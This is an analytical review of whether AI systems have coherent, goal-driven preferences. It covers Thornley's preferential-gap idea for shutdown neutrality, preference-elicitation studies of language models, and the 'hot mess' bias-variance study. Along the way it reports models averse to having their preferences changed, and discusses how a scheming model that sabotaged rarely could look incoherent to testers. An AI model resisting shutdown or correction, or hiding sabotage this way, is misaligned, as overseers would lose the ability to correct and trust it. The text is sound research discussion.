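In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a different reason to expect complete preferences. Wentworth had once argued that a market of traders could have no utility function of its own and still be impossible to exploit. Nate Soares persuaded him that such a system would have a reason to change.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both of them prefer the new one.

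| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. As a pair, they would then have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

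The contract has to be fair to both men. Suppose that over 100 evenings, John's veto would leave them with mushroom 20 times and David's would leave them with anchovy 40 times. If both men gave up their vetoes entirely, John would gain 60 units of utility and David would gain nothing. If John gives up his veto but a random draw cancels David's only half the time, they get anchovy as often as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, and each man gains 20 units. Wentworth and Lorell infer that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can do better by committing itself to complete ones.

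They list several weaknesses in their own argument, including that it requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley focused on the second weakness. Suppose the woman with the offer of job A could swap it for B, and then swap B for A-plus, which is job A at $61,000. If she accepts only definite improvements, she will refuse B and miss the better salary. But if she knows both offers are coming, she will take B to get A-plus, and doesn't need a contract. If she doesn't know, she will never find out what she missed, so she has no reason to change her preferences.

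A developer with foresight, or a training process, might still give complete preferences to a system that cannot plan ahead. Thornley accepts this but shows that it would not always help. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that choosing B would lead to A-plus, and that otherwise choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. An agent that chooses A with probability p then misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which equals 0.5 for any p. A fixed preference for A or B helps only if one kind of opportunity is more common.

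Another commenter argued that an agent might still have gaps that an observer couldn't see. Someone who takes B, and from then on refuses anything worse than A, can look from outside like a person who values A and B equally. Thornley replied that an observer has to specify what the preferences are about before judging. A person who pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavours, but not if they care about the sequence of trades. This is Shah's problem again, and it limits both sides because gaps are as hard to identify from behaviour alone as utilities are.

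Some critics objected to Thornley's title because the theorems exist and do concern coherence. One also made the more important objection that an AI could violate the axioms in some trivial situation that never comes up and be just as dangerous. Thornley answered that he was attacking the claim that every agent without a utility function could suffer a needless loss in at least one situation. He is right that this claim is false, but that provides little safety by itself. An AI with a preferential gap between two minor options could pursue everything else as relentlessly as a perfect maximiser.

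Thornley has proposed giving an AI a preferential gap between running for a short time and running for a long time. An AI with complete preferences will be neutral about when people shut it down only if it values the two exactly equally. The slightest advantage to either would give it a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. With the gap, a small advantage would not give it such a reason, just as the extra dollar did not settle the choice between the egg and the album. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their argument, if correct, would be bad news for proposals of this kind. Experiments are now needed to find out whether a gap would survive training.

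### Possible losses and actual losses

Even the premise that AI will avoid exploitation is open to doubt, because keeping choices consistent takes effort. If checking a set of choices for conflicts costs $100 in computing and would prevent a loss of $3, a sensible agent accepts the loss. A commenter on Thornley's post made a similar point about people, who often do better with shortcuts than with full calculations of expected value. Yudkowsky's caveat about computing costs allows for this, though he expected a very intelligent machine's remaining errors to be too subtle for us to notice.

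The money-pump argument also requires only that exploitation be possible, so it applies to the collector even if no dealer ever exploits him. Training can penalise only losses that occur during training and affect the score. A program trained to trade shares against skilled opponents would probably lose any cyclic preferences among those shares quickly. But training might never correct its cyclic preferences about being switched off, because they never lowered its score.

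The theorems therefore support the claim that if an agent has complete preferences over a stated set of outcomes, ignores options it has already turned down, and cannot be money-pumped, its choices will be close to those of some expected-utility maximiser. This gives the abstraction a clearer domain than recursive self-improvement has, and testers can use it to decide which patterns of choice to look for. But the claim does not meet Ngo's demand for an advance prediction about real systems, because the theorems do not establish whether training produces agents that satisfy the conditions, or what those agents would want.

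## Measured preferences of language models

Researchers can test whether training produces agents with consistent preferences by asking a language model thousands of questions about what it would choose. In these studies, a preference is a tendency to pick one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. If the money-pump argument is a good guide to real systems, the choices of more capable models should fit a utility function more closely.

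### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models do not always answer the same way twice, so the researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but by default the method samples only about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes that seem close in value or have rarely come up.

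They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. It treats each choice as if the language model drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose receiving a horse has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, so the language model should choose the horse Φ(1), or about 84 per cent, of the time. If both spreads were twice as large, it would choose the horse only 69 per cent of the time.

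The outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the spreads, so the fitted preferences can never be circular. A language model with many circular preferences will therefore fit the formula badly. To measure the fit, Mazeika and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting and checked whether the utilities predicted which outcome the model favoured. The predictions were correct 92.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3 per cent of the time for a simulated model that answered at random.

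The fit improved as models became more capable, with a correlation of 0.76 between fit and scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Circular preferences also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as coherence emerging with scale, but in most of their charts they measure scale by exam scores rather than by number of parameters.

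Expected utility requires the right treatment of risk as well as a good ranking, so the researchers also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. If the fitted utilities of $100 and nothing are 1 and −1, the lottery should have a utility of 0. The gap between the lotteries' fitted and expected utilities shrank as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The same trend appeared when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

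This result gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that large networks would assign weights to outcomes and possible futures and roughly multiply them. A set of crude habits would not obviously produce the same result. But the models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about sensible bets, and could have learned to give such answers without using the same calculation to decide what to do.

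GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, but also to having their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models already have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

### Wording, order and the missing neutral option

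To check whether their results depended on how the questions were presented, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, placed them in long software logs and relabelled the options. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed strongly correlated across these versions.

The order of the options was a bigger problem. For some pairs, a model kept answering "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question does not allow it. A model that always answers "A" picks a given outcome ten times out of ten in one order and never in the other, which averages to 50 per cent. Averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports this interpretation. But averaging does not help predict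 a single decision, because a deployed model is usually given its options once, in one order.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much larger effects of presentation when they tested five leading models on cultural values. They gave the models 180 survey questions and changed only whether the answer scale ran up or down, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the human populations of 15 countries. In a second test, models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it rated the letters significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

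They also repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral midpoint, the model ranked some countries above others, as it had in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair, and all 11 countries received the same score.

A forced choice makes preferences look complete because the model has no way to decline. Forced choices therefore cannot detect the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of asking 24 models about their values and warn that binary questions mix real preferences with effects of the method.

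Still, GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it values all lives equally. Developers train models to give such answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny any bias if asked directly. None of its answers shows what it would do if it were allocating medical aid.

### A test with better and worse versions

Predicting a model's choices among the same 500 outcomes is also a limited test of whether it has values, because values should extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder. A ladder about debt, for instance, would run from the most severe debt to the mildest. They had another model check the ladders and kept 100 whose steps were in a clear order.

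Each model then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that chooses an outcome over a rival half the time should choose a better version of that outcome over the same rival at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues counted a ladder as coherent against a rival only if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of ladder-rival pairs met this standard, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent.

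| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the mini version, with or without reasoning before answering, so coherence did not simply rise with size. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but GLM-4.5 was less coherent with it. Misunderstanding the ladders cannot explain the failures, because the models picked the better of two steps about 97 per cent of the time when comparing the two directly.

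However, the test is so strict that, with 20 trials, one changed answer can make a ladder fail. Most win rates still rose overall, and a curve that could not fall fit them closely, with an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A fall in the win rate can even be consistent with a Thurstonian utility function. If the rival outcome has a mean utility of 0 and a spread of 0.6, a step with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.8 beats it 84 per cent of the time. A better step, with a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1.2, beats it only 81 per cent of the time because the model's valuation of that step varies more. Conversely, a model passes if it gives the same answer at every step, and Opus 4.6 had the highest score partly because its win rates were unusually flat. The 59.5 per cent therefore shows that the models' preferences are less orderly than a single fixed ranking, but not that they are close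 to random.

*Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* can both be right, since a model can have very few circular preferences among a fixed set of outcomes and still respond unevenly when the outcomes change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. This instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. It matters more for expected utility than for a simple ranking, because the value of a gamble depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

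### Choices with consequences

If you ask a model whether it would prefer a horse or a kayak, its answer has no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead required 20 models to start work on whichever task they picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, which supports the trend in *Utility Engineering* with a different method. Several models again strongly favoured options in one position, a bias the researchers removed statistically.

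These choices determined what the model did next. But the model still made each choice by naming one of two options, and it did not have to give anything up to get the task it preferred.

Other researchers have checked whether preferences measured in one setting carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model earned for itself. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether models act on their preferences without being told to. According to a later summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), the models' preferences showed up in their donation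 advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman designed the most direct test of whether a preferred outcome motivates a model. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. First they repeated the forced-choice procedure with outcomes about saving people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that most of the preferences were sensible, such as a preference for saving more lives, but the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

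Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The researchers told the model that its entry was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The model wrote one version of each entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who did not know which outcome the writer had been promised, compared the two versions in both orders and decided by majority vote. The researchers collected 8,400 comparisons and left out ties.

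The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, but they should have won clearly more than half the time if the preferences motivated the models. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

| What the researchers compared | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
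| A plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. A direct plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations and made essays about 17 words longer, while a preferred outcome added less than one word. Larger differences in utility did not help, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with no prize. The result was similar on the essay task when the models could reason first. The interval is consistent with preferred outcomes having an average effect of three or four percentage points, but the plea for effort raised the win rate to about 27 points above chance.

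Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, but cost kept them from including the latest frontier models. They caution that such motivation could appear in other settings or in future systems. Coherence rose with capability in the forced-choice studies, so its influence on behaviour might also rise with capability.

A model in the experiment may also doubt the promise, a problem that using more expensive models would not fix. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, and the funded outcome has a utility of 10. The effort then adds 1 to expected utility. If the model assigns only a 1 per cent chance to the sponsor being real, this falls to 0.01, and a perfect consequentialist might not make the effort.

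The results for harmful outcomes complicate this explanation. The models' work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they responded to the promise in some way. They may have been trying to prevent the harm. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been responding to harmful words as they were trained to.

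### What a ranking without influence is worth

A utility function fitted to a model's answers is evidence that the model has a ranking, but consequentialism also requires the ranking to guide its actions. The delivery van's utilities were useful because the van changed its route when the odds changed. If a model ranks saving 1,000 lives near the top but works no harder for it than for outcomes it ranks lower, we can infer little from the ranking about what the model will do when nobody is asking it to choose.

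This weakens the most worrying interpretation of *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate between lives could still do harm if someone asked it to choose between patients, because that choice closely resembles the test. But the exchange rate is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o would work towards such a trade on its own. Slama and colleagues point out that a model cannot strategically pursue misaligned goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour.

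Some evidence suggests that preferences have a basis inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from larger models' internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes an internal signal in two models that tracked their choices between tasks as their preferences shifted across prompts. It also notes that a model can adopt personas with radically different preferences. A utility function measured for the usual assistant may therefore not apply when the instructions change, even if every persona uses the same internal mechanisms.

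A defender of consequentialism can reply that the concept applies to systems that pursue an outcome through many steps and change course when something blocks them, and that none of these experiments tests a model doing this. Answering "A" or "B" requires no plan, uses no scarce resource and leads to nothing the model can observe. Writing an entry for an imaginary contest is only slightly closer. The restriction to such systems predates the 2026 results, since Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction was limited to networks trained until they could solve many novel problems.

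The reply is reasonable, but if forced choices are too artificial for a failure to count against consequentialism, then the orderly answers to forced choices in *Utility Engineering* cannot count for much in its favour.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closer to the definition by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then working out how bad each outcome would have to be for the decision to make sense. Wang and colleagues report only moderate coherence with this method. A test inside the domain would go further by giving an agent a long task, a limited budget and two competing plans, then changing the odds of success to see whether the agent moved its spending.

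## Systematic and random errors in language models

Researchers can also look for evidence of goals in how models fail at tasks with a known right answer. An agent that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while the errors of an agent with no stable goal should vary. The classic worry about consequentialist AI is about the first kind of failure.

### The hot mess hypothesis

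The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence rest on the untested assumption that a very intelligent AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning that it will pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, change their goals and sabotage their own plans. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" predicts that the more intelligent an agent is, the less well a single goal explains its behavior. If so, a misaligned AI would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to carry out a plan to seize power.

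To test the idea, he asked acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. Neither group knew his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second.

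The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Several commenters on the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suspected that the raters had mostly ranked simplicity. A thermostat, for example, seems coherent because it does only one thing. The choice of examples may also explain the result for institutions. An institution can become famous by being clever or by being well coordinated, so the two qualities will tend to trade off among famous institutions even if they are unrelated in general.

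Incoherence also offers less protection than the essay suggested. The commenter gwern pointed out that people may be far less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had partly allowed for this, writing that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability times the fraction it applies coherently. If an AI's total ability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the AI becomes five times as effective.

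### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most tasks and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

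Suppose two models each answer a five-option question 100 times, and each is wrong 40 times. When wrong, the first model always gives the same answer, while the second gives each of the four wrong answers ten times. On the Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, a right answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as 2, so both models have an average error of 0.8. The first model's average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on one wrong option. Its squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the remaining 0.48 of its error is variance.

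| Wrong answers in 100 runs | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, the same wrong answer 40 times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| One question, four wrong answers 10 times each | 0.20 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Ten questions, 10 runs each, the same wrong answer every time on four of them | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

A theory of goal pursuit could explain the first model's mistakes. Perhaps a rival goal or a mistaken belief determines its answer on 40 per cent of runs, and an observer who knew this could predict what its next mistake would be. The second model's mistakes do not tend towards any particular outcome. Yet the measure classes both models as mostly incoherent, because the first still switches between the right answer and the wrong one. Only a model like the one in the third row, which fails the same way whenever it is given certain questions, scores 0.

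### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks were science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one question about disconnection on almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high, but a model with a stable preference for staying switched on, and no reason to hide it, would have kept to one answer.

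On every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

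That comparison controls for difficulty, but it does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may just be a sign that the model is struggling. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. If the only short argument leads to B, while longer ones lead to A, C and D, the answers from long runs will scatter whichever model produces them.

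*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (September 2026) found a similar but very weak pattern in agents' explanations of their decisions to wait or eat. Among the agents that failed, 0.43 per cent of the quarter with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89 per cent of the quarter with the densest. The correlation was only 0.04, so the density of an agent's reasoning barely predicts whether the agent will contradict itself.

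Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of those errors due to variance fell with model size on easy MMLU questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern, while Llama 3 models showed no rise even on the hardest questions.

Size had a clearer effect in an artificial experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The models learned to predict the next step from the current position, using data from 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each. They then took 2,048 steps on their own. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much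 faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the smaller models missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were optimizing toward a different point. The post also argues that the paper's abstract overstates the effect of size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons, the bowl experiment and his 2023 survey, showed a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. But the survey measures opinions, and the bowl experiment uses tiny models that can do only that task. For actual language models, the evidence supports only his more modest claim that greater size does not consistently make errors more systematic.

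Research on reliability supports that claim. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on which an agent completes a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 0.04 if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

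Developers can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. Averaging four answers from the second model in the example would cut its variance from 0.60 to 0.15, and variance's share of the total error from 75 to 43 per cent, but leave its bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email cannot average that action with three others.

### From errors to goals

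The paper infers that advanced AI is more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal. However, variance's share of total error can rise without any fall in systematic error. If squared bias stays at 0.3 while variance grows from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, variance's share rises from 25 to 50 per cent. RobertM adds that a model with tiny errors could have a variance a thousand times its bias and still be extremely capable.

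An agent can also drift further on longer tasks. Suppose squared bias stays at 0.1 and each step adds an independent error with a variance of 0.01. Variance then makes up half of the total error after 10 steps and 90 per cent after 90 steps, whatever the agent's goal. But an agent that kept checking its progress against a goal would correct much of this drift, so the rise in variance's share is some evidence that the tested models did not do this very well.

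Mistakes in exams are often unrelated to goals. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a consistent false belief, which would count as pure bias under the measure. Conversely, random behaviour can serve a goal. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive AI. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. That is true only if the schemer acts on its scheme most of the time in the situation tested. If a model gives the same wrong answer on a fraction p of runs and the right answer on the rest, variance makes up a share 1 − p of its error on the Brier score. A model that sabotaged its work in the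 same way on one run in a hundred would therefore look 99 per cent incoherent. If some feature of the task reliably triggered the sabotage, it would correctly count as bias, but only if the testers included that feature.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. One of them conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team rewrote. He still defended the inference, arguing that measured trends have predicted the behaviour of larger models better than thought experiments have. He added that AI companies train their models to make fewer errors overall and do little to select for a particular mix of bias and variance.

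Another commenter gave a better defence of the paper. If an AI were very capable and had settled on a wrong goal, it would usually be able to find the best way to reach that goal and would take it every time. Scattered errors are therefore evidence against such an AI. The evidence is weak, because the tests gave models little chance to learn or reveal a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between bias caused by falling short of the training objective and bias caused by training on the wrong objective. They believe that their tasks involved no meaningful amount of the second kind, but they worry that it could dominate as models improve.

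### Comparing an agent with the best route

A more direct approach is to give an agent a known goal and see how well the agent pursues it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of square grids with walls. The agent had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It could see the whole map, so the researchers could calculate the best moves and compare them with the agent's.

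All of the agent's moves were optimal in open grids, compared with only 66.6 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the agent was responding to the navigation problem rather than the layout of particular maps.

A low score does not by itself show a lack of goal pursuit, because an agent may be trying hard but be bad at mazes. Arghal and colleagues cite a measure by Everitt and others that judges an agent relative to its abilities. By this measure, an agent that solves 70 per cent of mazes is fully goal-directed if that is the most it can solve, but not if it could solve 95 per cent.

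The researchers also added keys to some grids. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it collected the key and reached the goal every time, so it could pursue an instrumental goal. But when they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. These errors were systematic, but they look more like a habit from training than a plan for reaching the goal square.

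To find out what the agent represented internally, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to read a map of the grid from its activations. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map.

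Some of those matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. In full mazes, where usually only one move is best, a random move would match about a quarter of the time, and the actual rate was 37.4 per cent. Reading a map from the activations also does not prove that the agent uses it. Altering the activations in a single layer did not change the agent's choices, which changed only when all the layers were altered at once.

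The probes also detected part of a plan. A probe correctly predicted the agent's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards. Predictions of the first five moves were entirely correct in only 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent, but that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The study provides reasonable evidence that one model pursued a simple goal from its instructions, with some planning ahead. It did not test for goals that came from the model rather than the instructions.

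### Imitation and planning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already given a reason to think that such experiments test the wrong kind of system. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a language model gets most of its abilities in the first stage of training, when it learns to imitate text, which doesn't require it to have goals.

The dangerous AI that Byrnes expects would instead resemble a brain and learn what to do entirely through reinforcement learning. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. It would choose actions because they were part of a plan, and past rewards would have determined which plans it wanted to carry out.

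Byrnes estimates that imitation is 99 per cent of the explanation when a current language model does something skilful. He supports this with invented figures for a difficult proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitation raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, imitation supplies about 95 per cent of the total improvement.

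This way of counting may understate the importance of reinforcement learning. In the same example, reinforcement learning makes a correct proof 300 times as common. If it strengthens habits of tracking outcomes and finding ways around obstacles, a small share of the total could turn an imitator into a planner. Byrnes accepts that his rule may stop holding if developers greatly expand this kind of training, because it selects for success by any available means. He also thinks that even a superintelligent AI could have what he calls "impure consequentialism", caring about how it acts as well as about results, as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does.

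Byrnes is claiming, as Yudkowsky did in defending his early work on RSI, that critics are studying the wrong subject. He made this claim before the 2026 experiments, so he did not invent it to escape their results. But it also means he cannot use language models as evidence for his forecast. He mostly accepts this, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, he still described the systems that worry him as profoundly different from language models.

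### The effect of more reinforcement learning

Developers had used reinforcement learning to teach the models in *The Hot Mess of AI* to reason, so the models were not pure imitators. The bowl experiment fits Byrnes's objection better, because its transformers learned only to copy an optimiser's steps and nobody rewarded them for reaching the bottom. It therefore shows how a copy of a planner goes wrong, and a system trained on results may go wrong differently.

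Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025. Developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning since then, but they do not publish enough detail to show how much of a model's behaviour now comes from it. The best public sign of a change is the length of the software tasks that agents can now finish. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovered from one, it would complete a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. Agents that succeed at such tasks must either make mistakes very rarely or notice them and return to the objective.

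That is much closer to consequentialism than choosing between a horse and a kayak. But it does not prove planning in Byrnes's sense, because a model could imitate the many examples in human text of people finding and fixing their mistakes. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a 2026 conversation prompted by how capable yet friendly Claude Code had become, discusses whether the later stages of training add only a "thin layer" of consequentialism.

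Researchers could test this by comparing the same model before and after heavy reinforcement learning, on tasks where the reward differs slightly from what the designers wanted. If Byrnes is right, the model's errors would become less scattered and more often be ones that earn reward. That result would not surprise Hägele and colleagues, who expect scattered errors on long tasks when the training objective is sound, but also conclude that their findings make it relatively more important to study models that exploit flaws in their rewards.

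## Harmful actions by AI agents to protect their goals

The consequentialism abstraction predicts that AI systems with very different goals will seek many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, because these are useful for almost any goal. Since 2025, researchers have tested a version of this prediction by threatening a model's assigned goal and giving the model a harmful way to protect it.

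### Why different goals might lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless designers counteract them. One such drive is self-improvement. Omohundro thought that a goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, and would then clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. If he is right, consequentialist systems will pursue RSI and become more consequentialist as a result.

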